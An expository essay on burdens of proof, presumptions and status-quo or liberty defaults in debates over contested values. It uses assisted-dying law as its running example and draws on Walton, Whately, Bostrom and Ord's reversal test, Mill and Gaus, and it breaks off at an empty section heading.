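# Burden of Proof and Default Positions in Debates over Contested Values

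## What a burden of proof does in a debate about values

A burden of proof is the duty of one side in a dispute to make its case or lose. It decides the outcome when both sides have argued well but neither has won the argument. The best-known example is the criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt and the defendant can usually win by showing that it has not. Burdens of proof also operate in parliaments, ethics committees, debating competitions and private arguments about what a society should permit, often without anyone mentioning them.

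Suppose two countries are debating assisted dying. One forbids doctors to help a terminally ill adult to die, and the other allows it. In both, the same two speakers give the same speeches to the same judge. The speaker for permission argues that a competent adult may decide how her own life ends, and that medicine cannot relieve all suffering. The speaker for prohibition argues that doctors ought not to take part in ending a life, and that some patients will ask to die because they fear costing their families too much. The judge finds both speakers persuasive and cannot choose between them. Both countries follow the rule that existing law stands unless someone makes the case for changing it, so the ban survives in one and the permission survives in the other, only because each was already the law.

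That rule is a status-quo default. A default is the outcome that takes effect if neither side meets the standard of proof. The standard of proof is how strong a case must be to meet the burden, for example "more likely than not". A presumption is a claim or practice that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. The proponent is the side that must establish the proposition under debate, and the opponent need only show that the proponent has not done so. The two speakers exchanged these roles when they crossed the border, though neither had changed her mind.

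Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines the burden as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. He compares it to a balance, in which weight on one side makes the other side lighter. A debate that must end in a decision also needs a default, because the judge must still decide when the argument is not strong enough.

An outcome reached by default leaves the moral question open. Kauffeld (2002), in *The Ordinary Practice of Presuming and Presumption*, illustrates this with a national ban on nuclear tests. On the traditional view, which goes back to the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, people may infer from the ban's existence that it is satisfactory until its critics show otherwise. They may not infer that it is the best policy, or even probably the best. Walton draws a similar line for the argument from ignorance, the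 step from "nobody has proved A" to "A is false". If a customer has lost her receipt and cannot prove that she left a dress at the cleaner's, the court rightly finds for the cleaner because the burden of proof was hers. But she would commit a fallacy if she argued that the cleaner must have the dress because he cannot prove otherwise. Similarly, a country that bans assisted dying can correctly apply the burden of proof by keeping the ban when nobody has shown that it should be lifted, but it does not follow that assisted dying is wrong.

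### Who loses, and who must speak next

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge is still undecided at the end. Harris, a legal scholar, frames the question as "who should lose if some disputed fact is not clear". The burden of production determines who must bring the next argument or piece of evidence. Broun traced the long search for a uniform legal rule about presumptions and concluded that it had failed because presumptions serve different policies, with some moving only the burden of production and others allocating the burden of persuasion.

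In the country with the ban, the speaker for permission carries the burden of persuasion throughout. Suppose she opens with testimony from patients whose pain no drug relieves. The burden of production then passes to her opponent, because if he doesn't answer, the judge may accept the testimony as it stands. He replies that better palliative care would reach most of these patients, and the burden of production returns to her. It may shift many times, but if the judge is still in doubt at the close, the speaker for permission loses. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007), a survey of the main rival accounts, reports that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the same distinction in 1977 between a burden that stays with the side that started the dispute and one that moves with the evidence.

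A burden of proof can also apply to the whole case, which Walton calls a global burden, or to a single claim, which he calls a local one. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt, but a defendant who pleads insanity may have to prove it. Likewise, in a country with a ban, the speaker for prohibition has no burden on the whole case, but he takes on a local one when he claims that relatives will put pressure on the sick. If he cannot support that claim, the judge should disregard it, but the speaker may still win.

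People often make a claim in a debate simply by using a loaded word. In Walton's example, a minister was asked in parliament why a member's constituents were the targets of "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. He answered that the government was retraining employees and proceeding humanely, but he didn't challenge the description. His best reply would have been to ask the questioner to justify it. Debates about values are full of such words. "Killing" and "death with dignity" each contain a moral claim, and the other side can ask whoever uses them to defend it.

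When both sides make claims, both have a duty to defend them, but one side has to go first. van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, treat going first as a separate duty, which falls on whoever departs from the premises the two speakers share. In one of their dialogues, a speaker accuses another of dropping her purple vase and, when he denies it, demands that he convince her. She should begin instead, because her accusation upsets what the two had so far accepted about each other. If she had told him the time of a train and he had doubted it, he should begin. The shared premises need not match current law, so this rule can assign the duty to a different speaker than the status-quo default would.

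### Three ways of assigning a burden

A debate's rules of procedure and judging can place the burden of proof on one side by specifying the outcome if neither side wins, by giving the sides unequal roles, or by setting the threshold for winning.

The two countries used the tie rule. Debating contests can do without one, because a contest may simply end level. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, whose audience voted before and after the speeches; the side that had gained votes won. He turns this into a formula. If the plausibility of the proponent's thesis goes from x to y, and that of the respondent's thesis from u to z, the proponent wins when

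y − x > z − u.

If a thesis becomes less plausible, its gain counts as zero. If both theses gain equally, the debate is a tie, and if neither gains, neither side has met its burden. Suppose 30 people in an audience of 100 favour legalising assisted dying before the debate and 38 favour it afterwards. The speaker for legalisation wins, though 62 people still disagree with her. This method gives both speakers the same burden even when one starts with the less popular view.

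A country cannot leave a debate over assisted dying as a tie, because it will still have some law on the subject the next morning. Walton himself observes that on questions of how to live, even doing nothing is a kind of action. A lawmaking protocol without a tie rule therefore still has a default, which is the existing law.

Walton separates disputes in which each side must prove a thesis contrary to the other's from those in which one side must prove a thesis and the other need only cast doubt on it. In the second kind, the speaker for prohibition in the country with the ban can win by showing that the proposed safeguards are unproven. He does not have to show that assisted dying is wrong or answer for how the ban harms dying patients. In the country that permits assisted dying, the speaker for permission has the same easy task, since she can win by showing that her opponent has not proved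 the existing safeguards inadequate.

The maxim "she who asserts must prove" does not settle who bears the burden of proof. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, identifies three ways to read it as assigning an unequal burden: the burden falls on whoever speaks first, on whoever challenges accepted practices or beliefs, or on whoever makes a positive claim. In the assisted-dying debate, these readings can place the burden on different people. The third may not single anyone out, since "patients have a right to choose" and "doctors have a duty not to kill" are both positive claims. Bodlović also notes the view that when both parties hold positions, both ordinarily bear a burden.

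A threshold burdens the proponent by raising the standard of proof. Walton lists three standards that American law recognises: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the lowest, the default matters only to a judge who finds the two cases about equal. Under the highest, it also decides the outcome for every judge who leans towards the proponent without being sure. A debate with equal speaking time and equal roles can therefore still heavily favour the opponent if the threshold is very high. How high the threshold ought to be depends on how bad each of the two possible errors would be relative to the other, and decision theory makes this relation exact.

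### What could justify a presumption

In 1983 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit asked what justifies presuming one thing rather than its opposite. Godden and Walton set out her analysis. A presumption rule connects a fact P, which triggers it, with a further claim Q, and the inference runs:

1. If P, presume Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore, presumably, Q.

A court may presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead. The rule is for people who must act but lack the information to settle the matter; anyone who does not have to decide can suspend judgment. It allows people to proceed as if the missing person were dead, but does not establish that they are. In *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, Engel (2021) argues that this legal model does not fit presumption in general, which also involves an attitude towards the truth. The model seems right for a judge applying a default, since he can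 uphold a ban on assisted dying without coming to believe anything new about the practice.

A court that must decide what to do with a missing person's estate could presume him dead and distribute it, or presume him alive and preserve it. The need to decide does not by itself give a reason to choose one presumption over the other, so Ullmann-Margalit required a further justification, which may be epistemic, moral or procedural.

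A presumption can be justified on epistemic grounds if the presumed claim is probably true, as when someone missing for seven years is presumed dead. It can be justified on moral grounds if an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. On Walton's account, the law presumes innocence because evidence about past events is uncertain and the law treats convicting the innocent as a greater injustice than freeing the guilty. A presumption can also be justified on procedural grounds if it helps the parties reach a decision. In Bodlović's example, David tells Luke that it is Luke's turn to buy the drinks, but Luke bought the last round and has the receipt in his pocket. Although David made the claim, the dispute ends sooner if Luke has to prove his side.

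These grounds can favour different sides, so we need a way to compare them. In a later passage of *Reasoning Practically*, Ullmann-Margalit (2000) discusses a presumption in favour of having more knowledge. She treats defending it as defending the belief that following it leads to better results in the long run than following its opposite, and she measures results by how well people fulfil their goals. People who share goals can use this test, but the two speakers on assisted dying want different things from the law and would judge the same long-run results differently.

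Other writers base presumptions on different grounds, and the choice affects who bears the burden. Cronkhite (1966) gave the presumption to whichever position is attacked, regardless of the status quo. On his view, a defender of the ban who opens with the motion "this country should keep its ban" takes on the burden, so whoever words the motion may decide who has to prove what. Freeman (2005) held that a claim has a presumption in its favor when it is supported by a suitable source, such as common knowledge or an expert. On a moral question, the speakers may well disagree about which sources are suitable. Alfred Sidgwick had already objected in 1884 that nobody has the authority to lay down such rules outside special institutions. In ordinary argument, he thought, the only consequences of misplacing the burden are that an assertion goes untested and the audience remains unconvinced. He seems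 right about conversation, but a legislature or a debating society is an institution that can make a burden binding.

Godden and Walton accept several kinds of foundation for a presumption, and hold that its strength depends on the strength of its foundation. They also hold that anyone who invokes a disputed presumption rule must defend it. But the presumptions they mainly consider apply to single claims and usually shift only the burden of production. Once the other side has brought adequate evidence, the presumption lapses and the claim must be judged on its merits. Such a presumption in favour of the ban would lapse at the first serious argument for legalisation. It would not help the judge who was still undecided at the end, so the rule that decides his case needs a separate justification.

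### Why values make the choice harder

People can discover that a presumption of fact was mistaken, as when the missing man returns or Luke finds his receipt, and a legal system can change its rule if such errors are common enough. Evidence could also settle parts of the assisted-dying debate, such as how often relatives put pressure on patients or how much pain good palliative care leaves untreated. Even with those figures, the speakers might still disagree about whether a patient's free choice outweighs a doctor's reason not to end a life, and it is hard to name an event that would show the default to have been mistaken. People do change their minds on such questions, but they have no agreed test for whether the change was a correction. On Ullmann-Margalit's account, a lack of evidence can trigger a presumption, but only evidence about the presumed fact can rebut it. If no evidence can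 settle the point, a presumption may last indefinitely for reasons unconnected with its merits.

*Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, a critique of Walton's work, objects that talk of a burden shifting back and forth is misleading when people deliberate about action, because they are discussing a proposal rather than a proposition. The objection has some force here. If the speaker for prohibition proves that legalisation carries a real risk of pressure, the relief of suffering is still a reason to legalise, and the judge has to weigh the two. This is a reason not to treat each reply as cancelling the argument before it. But a default is still needed, because the weighing may not settle the question.

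The two sides also disagree about which error would be worse. If a country wrongly keeps its ban, some people endure suffering that they had competently chosen to end. If it wrongly legalises, some people die who, under less pressure, would have chosen to live, and on the prohibitionist's view doctors do a grave wrong even when the choice is free. Each speaker weighs these errors using the same values that divide them. Walton gives the example of a doctor in an emergency, who should "err on the side of life" when the danger is unclear and the drawbacks of acting are acceptable. That is easy to accept in an emergency room, since the patient presumably wants to live. But when applied to a dying patient who has asked for help to die, the maxim assumes what the speaker for prohibition has to argue, just as "When in doubt, let her choose" assumes what the speaker for permission has to argue.

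## Arguments for and against favouring the status quo

A judge can apply the status-quo default without first taking sides on assisted dying, because the default is not based on the value of either life or choice. Its supporters still have to explain why a law should stay in place when a debate is drawn, simply because it is already in force, if one of the two speakers believes it does serious harm.

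### Whately and the occupied ground

Discussions of presumption usually start with Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric*, first published in 1828. He described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground" and, in a passage quoted in *The Play Of Presumption* (2002), denied that it is a "preponderance of probability". For example, a man living in a house may keep it until a rival proves a better claim, but a court that lets him stay has not judged that he is probably the owner.

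Whately placed the burden of proof on those who challenged existing institutions and prevailing opinions. Walker's *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof* describes how Whately applied this rule to his own religion. The first Christians had to prove their case because the presumption was against them, but once Christianity was established, the burden shifted to its critics. The Protestant reformers had to justify everything they changed in the Church, but not what they left alone.

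Walker concludes that Whately built the system to justify religious beliefs he already held. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, reports the same suspicion of special pleading, along with Kauffeld's complaint that Whately gave no clear criteria for deciding which presumptions are justified. Walker's best evidence is that Whately assigned the presumption inconsistently. Whately held that Christians who baptise infants need not defend the practice, because the burden falls on opponents of an existing practice. By the same reasoning, church tradition should have had the presumption, because many theologians had treated it as an authority since the seventh century. Whately instead gave the presumption to the commands of Christ and the apostles, and asked for proof from anyone who added to them. Walker points out that this second rule would have put the burden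 on defenders of infant baptism, which neither Christ nor the apostles commanded.

Whately's motive does not show that his rule is wrong, and the rule did not always favour his side. It put the burden on the apostles, and it gave Presbyterians as much of a presumption in favour of their church as Anglicans had in favour of theirs. He also thought the presumption could be a disadvantage, since believers who have never had to defend their faith may lose it when they meet an objection they cannot answer. He allowed the presumption to change sides. Someone who attacks an existing restriction can argue that every restriction is in itself an evil, and the restriction's defender must then justify it. *Presumption and burden of proof in Whately's speech* examines his 1833 speech in Parliament for a bill to repeal the civil disabilities of Jews. Foust (2025), in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, argues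 that scholars of rhetoric have underrated Whately.

The inconsistency is harder to answer. Suppose the country that allows assisted dying legalised it five years ago, after centuries of prohibition. The presumption favours permission if we treat the current law as the existing practice, but it favours a ban if we treat the older prohibition that way, as Whately did the apostles' commands. In the other country, his remark about restrictions could make the presumption favour permission even though the existing law is a ban. We therefore can't apply the rule until we know which practice counts as the existing one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised this problem about baselines more generally.

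### The principle of inertia

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca (1969), in *The New Rhetoric*, extend the asymmetry from institutions to argument in general. Under their principle of inertia, people need no special reason to go on thinking or acting as they have before, but they need a reason to change. They connect the principle with precedent. If like cases deserve like treatment, anyone who wants to depart from an earlier decision should explain what is different this time. It's hard to see how people could argue without such a principle, because they would have to defend every shared belief before they could use it.

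In the country with the ban, the speaker for permission meets this demand once she gives a serious reason for changing the law. If her opponent gives an equally good reply, the principle does not clearly settle who should win, because people can disagree about whether her reason is still sufficient.

Both speakers can also appeal to what their country already accepts. Suppose the country with the ban lets competent patients refuse treatment that would keep them alive. The speaker for permission can argue that helping a patient to die is similar and should also be allowed. Her opponent can answer that supplying a lethal drug is different from letting a disease run its course. A preference for the status quo does not favour either argument.

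### Costs, survival and reliance

The simplest argument for the status quo is that change is expensive. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) mostly criticises attachment to the status quo but accepts this argument in some cases. For example, few people doubt that the metric system is better than American customary units, yet the cost of switching might exceed the benefit. Bostrom and Ord add that such costs are easy to overstate, because a society pays them once and then keeps the benefits.

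Changing the law on assisted dying takes work in either direction. A country that legalises it has to write safeguards and train doctors, while one that bans it again has to close a service and decide what to do about patients whose requests doctors have already approved. Supporters and opponents would both think this work minor compared with what they believe is at stake every year. It could still decide the matter in favour of the existing law for a judge who thought the two laws otherwise exactly equal. But a judge who is undecided because he can't compare a patient's freedom with a doctor's duty at all might well stay undecided when one side has a small extra drawback.

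An argument by the economist Michael Mandler works better for this second kind of judge. As Nebel explains it in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), someone who cannot rank all her options can protect herself by leaving the status quo only for something at least as good. Without such a rule, a legislature that could not rank the two laws might legalise assisted dying one year and ban it again the next, and so pay for two changes only to return to its original law. This is a good reason not to keep switching, and it applies equally in both countries. It is a weaker reason against a single change that the legislature intends to keep.

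Another argument for the status quo is that an old rule has probably lasted because it does some good, even if nobody can say what. Bostrom and Ord discuss a biological version, in which the human heart is probably about the right size for the body because evolution would have selected against a worse ratio. They accept this inference only when the trait has the same role now as when it evolved, the trade-offs have not changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped our ancestors reproduce is also what makes our lives go well. For example, a taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce, but it is harmful in a rich country today.

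The long survival of a ban on assisted dying may not be good evidence in its favour. Medicine can now keep some patients alive through a much longer decline than it could when the ban began, and a law can keep the political support it needs to survive without being good. A defender of the ban might reply that patients need to trust their doctors as much as they ever did. The argument from survival gives little support to a law that has permitted assisted dying for only five years. But records from those years of who asked to die and why, if they exist, would be better evidence than the law's survival.

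Using either cost or survival to justify a default can also mean counting the same reason twice. Both are reasons for thinking one law better than the other, so the speakers can raise them in the debate. If the judge has already considered that the ban has stood for centuries, and is still undecided, he would be double-counting that fact if he used it to break the tie. Whately avoided this mistake by separating presumption from probability, but he then needed some other reason to favour the occupant.

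The argument from reliance looks more promising, because people plan around whatever rule is in force. A nurse in the country with the ban may have chosen hospice work because nobody there would ask her to help end a life. A patient in the other country may have agreed to risky surgery because he knew he could ask for help to die if it failed. But a legislature can often protect such people while still changing the law, by letting staff refuse to take part or by honouring requests that doctors have already approved. Reliance is therefore a strong argument for making any change carefully, but a much weaker one against changing the law at all.

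Nebel uses a thought experiment to set aside the costs of change and people's reliance on existing rules. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right if Parliament agrees. The genie will reverse every road sign, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Nebel expects many people to say that Parliament would then have no reason to prefer the left. If they are right, the only reason to keep driving on the left was the trouble of switching.

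### Cohen on existing things of value

On Nebel's account, the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Someone who would let a great painting burn because an equally good one would replace it treats the painting as a mere container for value. Nebel compares this with love. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones.

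Cohen's reason for preserving existing things is not absolute, and it applies only to things that have value, so it is no reason to preserve an injustice. Cohen's example of a mixed case is ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving what is valuable, though we may rightly regret what we lose by ending them.

In the country with the ban, the speaker for prohibition could say that a medical profession that never helps to end a life is a valuable tradition, and that a country that gives it up can't easily get it back. In the other country, the speaker for permission could say the same of letting people die when they choose, with their families beside them. Each would deny that the other's tradition is valuable. The speaker for permission thinks the ban is an injustice to the dying, while her opponent thinks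 that permission makes doctors complicit in wrongful deaths. A judge who could tell which of them was right would probably not need a default. Cohen's argument can help only a judge who sees real value in the existing practice and still cannot decide whether to change it.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that many people who defend the status quo have no such reason. Psychologists have found that people favour an option merely because it is the current one, and Bostrom and Ord propose a way of detecting this bias in moral arguments. Their main example is a safe and affordable genetic technique for raising human intelligence. Some critics expect it to have bad consequences overall, perhaps because cleverer people would be more easily bored or would invent worse weapons. The test proceeds as follows:

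1. Someone judges that changing a quantity in one direction, such as raising intelligence, would make things worse overall.
2. We ask whether changing it in the other direction would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, she has to explain why no change to the quantity could improve our position.
4. If she cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Most critics of enhancement would also oppose making people less intelligent. They must then believe that our present intelligence is a local optimum, a value from which any small move makes things worse. We can write G(x) for how good the consequences are when average intelligence is x. The present value x₀ is a local optimum if, for every small change e,

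G(x₀ + e) < G(x₀) and G(x₀ − e) < G(x₀).

On a smooth curve, this requires the slope at x₀ to be zero. At most points on a typical curve the slope isn't zero, so a small step in one direction or the other would be an improvement. It would be a surprising coincidence if human intelligence had stopped at one of the few points where no such step exists.

A critic can meet the challenge by explaining the coincidence, or by giving a reason to keep the present value even if it is not the best. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably have no net benefit, because we have built our vehicles and houses for people of our present height. The philosopher Michael Sandel may also pass the test, since he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like and to prefer that parents have less.

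One argument for favouring the status quo is that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Its members could not have foreseen music or literature, so they would have underestimated the gains.

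Bostrom and Ord use the double reversal test to answer critics who oppose cognitive enhancement because of its risks or the difficulty of the transition. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a gene therapy that will permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would agree to use it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer unless someone intervenes. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. If we agree, we seem to believe that higher intelligence would be good, even after accounting for the risks and the difficulty of adjusting to it. That gives us a strong reason to favour enhancement in the actual world too.

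The story separates two meanings of "status quo", keeping intelligence at its present level and leaving things alone. People who want to keep the present level have to act when the poison arrives and again when it leaves, because leaving things alone would then let intelligence rise. Someone who only wants to preserve the status quo has to say which meaning she intends. Bostrom and Ord concede that the two cases might differ for someone who thinks that acting is morally different from allowing, and they limit their conclusion to the value of the consequences.

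Bostrom and Ord's reversal test moves the burden of proof from the person who wants change, where Whately put it, to the person who says that the present value is better than any higher or lower one. They argue that a value picked without regard to its merits is unlikely to be the best. If a critic of enhancement fails to meet this burden, we have a reason to suspect her judgment, but concluding from her failure that enhancement would be good would be an argument from ignorance.

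### Replies to the test

Nebel first replies by defining status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, which leaves open whether the tendency is irrational. One sign of this bias is that we would lose the preference if we learned that the option was not the status quo. The two speakers on assisted dying do not show this sign, but the judge does, because the judge's verdict changes from one side of the border to the other.

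This need not make the judge inconsistent. Suppose B is the ban and P is permission, and a subscript marks the law in force. His verdicts are then

B ≻_B P and P ≻_P B,

which say that he favours the ban when starting from the ban, and permission when starting from permission. He would contradict himself only if he favoured each over the other from the same starting point. Nebel takes this way of writing preferences from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who used it to describe how people choose.

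Some philosophers hold that preferences can be irrational only if they are uninformed or arbitrary. Nebel argues that neither ground shows status quo bias to be irrational. Experimenters have found the bias even where missing information doesn't seem to explain it. A preference for what exists now depends on when someone has it, but that need not make it arbitrary. A preference for what is good for me similarly depends on who has it, and it can be perfectly rational.

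These points show only that the usual objections fail. To justify the bias positively, Nebel relies on Cohen. An opponent of enhancement can argue that changing our intelligence in either direction would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our way of life. She can then pass the reversal test without claiming that our present intelligence is the level we should choose if we were starting afresh. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence may still outweigh her reason. He also warns that people may give Cohen's principle too much weight and use it to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway. This seems the right conclusion about enhancement, but it leaves open the difficult question of how much existing things matter.

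*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their reversal test and clarify the burden it imposes, and that opponents of enhancement can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked. Clarke doubts that greater intelligence would have benefited the *Australopithecus* tribe in their example as much as they suppose. Its members would probably have lived longer, but people in pre-industrial societies seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so he sees no good reason to think the tribe's lives would have been happier. He also considers the worry that cleverer people would remain as selfish and parochial as we are. One could propose improving their morals as well, but Clarke thinks biological attempts to do so are very unlikely to succeed.

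Clarke does defend the test against one objection from Alfred Nordmann, who compared Bostrom and Ord to creationists demanding equal standing for their theory because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. Clarke answers that creationists are trying to escape a burden of proof that the evidence has placed on them, whereas Bostrom and Ord are trying to place one on their opponents. He adds that opposition to enhancement has far less evidence behind it than evolution does.

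Clarke also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. They limit it to quantities that vary continuously, and say that it gives a less definite verdict on large changes. Some details of a law permitting assisted dying can be varied in small steps, but the choice between permitting and banning it cannot. Suppose the law admits patients with less than six months to live. A legislator who opposes both three months and twelve can fairly be asked why six is better. She might answer that a committee chose six after considering the alternatives.

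The speaker for prohibition wants zero assisted deaths, the lowest possible number, so nobody can ask him whether fewer would be better. If he believes that a doctor must never help to end a life, he has already justified zero by appealing to a duty that Bostrom and Ord's test was not designed to assess. The speaker for permission is in a similar position when she argues from a patient's right to choose. The test can challenge either speaker only on claims about consequences, such as how many patients a particular safeguard would protect.

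## Arguments for and against a presumption of liberty

Under a presumption of liberty, people may act as they choose unless someone makes the case for interfering. If one country bans assisted dying and another permits it, an undecided judge who followed this presumption would lift the ban in the first and leave the law alone in the second. The verdict would not depend on which law was already in force, but it would favour supporters of legal assisted dying in both countries. Opponents can fairly ask why they should always bear the burden of proof.

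### Mill's two presumptions

The presumption has older precedents, such as the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind, but modern writers often start with the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill placed the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". He meant this to cover both limits on what anybody may do and rules that bar one kind of person from doing what others may. He therefore presumed in favour of both freedom and impartiality. The laws that subordinated women to men violated both, so he thought their defenders should lose the argument unless they could remove all doubt.

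Mill complained that he was not allowed to use this rule when he argued against the subordination of women. In other disputes, whoever makes a claim has to support it. An accuser must prove the murder, and a historian who says the siege of Troy happened must produce evidence. But because the subordination of women was nearly universal, the public expected its critics to answer every argument in its favour, including those nobody had yet made.

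Mill could have insisted on his own presumption of liberty, but he agreed to let custom count against him unless he could show that it existed for reasons other than its merits. He allowed that a widespread practice is some evidence of its own value if people adopted it after trying the alternatives. But he argued that no society had tried equality between the sexes. Men's authority, in his account, began with their greater physical strength, and the law later made it a right. He did not think the long survival of that authority proved much either, because people with power rarely give it up.

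The speaker for permission could likewise ask whether legislators ever compared the ban on assisted dying with a regulated alternative. Her opponent has a better reply than the defenders of male authority had, because he can say that laws against killing protect the weak from the strong and so can't be dismissed as products of domination. Mill's method removes the presumption in favor of custom only where the history supports him, and the two speakers would disagree about the history of these laws.

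### Alan's pebbles

Later liberals stated the presumption in different ways. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), held that liberty should be the norm and that coercion always needs a special justification. John Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), presumed against legal and other restrictions on conduct unless there is sufficient reason for them. Rawls's version covers more than coercion. Imprisoning a doctor for helping a patient to die is coercion, so both versions require a justification. If her medical association expels her instead, that may not be coercion, but it restricts her conduct, so Rawls would still require a reason. He also denied that liberty as such has any special priority, which suggests that a fairly ordinary reason could be enough.

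These statements of the presumption give no reason to accept it. The philosopher Stanley Benn tried to give one in *A Theory of Freedom* (1988). He imagined Alan sitting on a public beach, splitting one pebble with another. Betty may ask out of curiosity what he is doing, but he does not owe her an answer. If she asked him to justify himself, she would be implying that he had done something wrong. But if she handcuffs him or carries off all the pebbles within his reach, Alan can demand a justification. Betty cannot reply that he never gave her one for splitting pebbles, because he was not interfering with her. Benn concluded that the burden of justification falls on the person who interferes.

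The philosopher Gerald Gaus made this example central to his political theory. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), he cites it together with Feinberg and Rawls, though he adds in a note that the presumption itself needs an argument. He thinks Benn's asymmetry also holds between citizens and the state, so that a state has to justify its coercive laws while a citizen can go about her business without explaining herself.

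### "No law" as the default

Public-reason liberalism is the view that laws must be justifiable to everyone they bind. Gaus combines this view with the presumption of liberty, so that a coercive law needs a justification that every member of the public has reason to accept. If a proposed law fails this test, the default is no law on the matter.

Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, sets out Gaus's example. Four people rank four possible laws, A to D, and also the option of having no law:

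| Rank | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | D | B | B |
| 4 | No law | No law | D | No law |
| 5 | D | C | No law | C |

Write 0 for having no law, and L ≻ᵢ 0 for "person i ranks law L above no law". A law is eligible only if

L ≻ᵢ 0 for every person i.

Betty and Doris would rather have no law than C, and Alf would rather have no law than D. That leaves A and B, and the group may choose between them by voting or by some other reasonable procedure. Each person can veto any law but cannot veto having no law. If Alf had preferred no law to all four, there would be no law, even though Charlie thinks that the worst result.

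With no law on assisted dying, any doctor could help any adult who asked. The speaker who favors permission might dislike this but still prefer it to a ban, in which case she can veto the ban. Her opponent may think having no law is the worst option, but he cannot veto it. Both might prefer a law with strict safeguards to no law, and that law would then be eligible.

The result changes if we ask about a larger part of the law. In Lister's discussion of taxes, a libertarian can veto a redistributive tax if the alternative is not having it. But if the tax is part of a system of property law, and everyone would prefer any of several such systems, including some with the tax, to having no property law, then the systems with the tax are eligible too. Similarly, both speakers would presumably rather have a homicide law, with or without an exception for assisted dying, than none at all. Both versions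 are then eligible, and voters may choose either. So someone has to decide how much of the law is up for debate before anyone can use the default to settle the matter. Lister argues that reasonable people will disagree about such questions, and hence about which laws are eligible.

He prefers to apply the test to reasons. Legislators should set aside any reason that some reasonable people cannot accept, and may then pass any law that the remaining reasons plausibly support. They would have to ignore the claim that life belongs to God, and perhaps also the claim that self-rule is the highest human good. They could still consider patients' pain and possible pressure from relatives. Under this version the default is to exclude a disputed reason, so neither speaker wins automatically.

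Gaus denies that "no law" means chaos, because people can still coordinate through social practices. His critics worry more about coercion by other people. In *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, Boettcher (2016) argues that political decision-making about a society's basic institutions needs justifying, not only coercive law. Boettcher suggests that a state that declines to regulate jobs or guarantee health care may leave people open to coercion it could have prevented. The speaker for prohibition can make the same point about a sick woman whose family wants her to die. In *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, the philosopher Jonathan Quong raises a further objection to Gaus, arguing that if everyone had to have conclusive reason to accept a principle of justice, no principle specific enough to guide action would pass.

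### De Jasay's argument from asymmetry

The economist Anthony de Jasay wanted a presumption of liberty that did not depend on the value of liberty. The encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* presents his argument as one from logic alone. Suppose people disagree about whether someone should be free to do an act x. The two sides are defending these claims:

- Challenger: there is some reason r that is sufficient to forbid x.
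- Actor: for every possible reason r, r is not sufficient to forbid x.

De Jasay thinks it would be nonsensical to give the burden of proof to the person who wants to act. A challenger can establish her claim by finding one good reason against the action, but the actor would have to refute every possible reason, and the list is endless. De Jasay defends the presumption of innocence in the same way. A prosecutor can prove that a man committed a crime, but the man cannot prove that he has never committed any.

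This seems a good argument against asking anyone to refute every conceivable objection, which is what Mill said the public asked of him. But we rarely need to ask for so much. A building inspector can require a builder to show that a new house meets the fire code without requiring proof that nothing could ever go wrong with it. In a debate, the speaker who argues for permission could likewise have to answer only the objections her opponent raises. She could meet that burden, so we can place it on her without demanding the logically impossible.

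The challenger may also be unable to do what de Jasay expects of her. She can verify that relatives sometimes pressure patients, but the speakers disagree about whether that is a sufficient reason for a ban. That is a moral question, and further facts about relatives need not settle it.

The argument works less well when the disputed act itself restricts someone. A legislature's vote for a ban is an act, just as Betty's removal of the pebbles is. If x is the vote, opponents of the ban must find a sufficient reason against passing it, so the argument that protected the doctor also protects the ban.

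De Jasay accepts significant harm to others as a sufficient reason against an act, so he could answer that a ban harms the people it restricts. That would often defeat the legislature's claim. But the speaker for prohibition also says that assisted dying harms people, so a judge would have to compare the two harms. De Jasay could instead say that the presumption protects individuals and not governments. Many liberals would agree, but they would be relying on a view about whom we ought to protect. The difference between proving "some" and proving "none" gives no reason to limit the presumption to individuals, because it applies equally to Betty, the doctor and the legislature.

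### When liberty is the only concern

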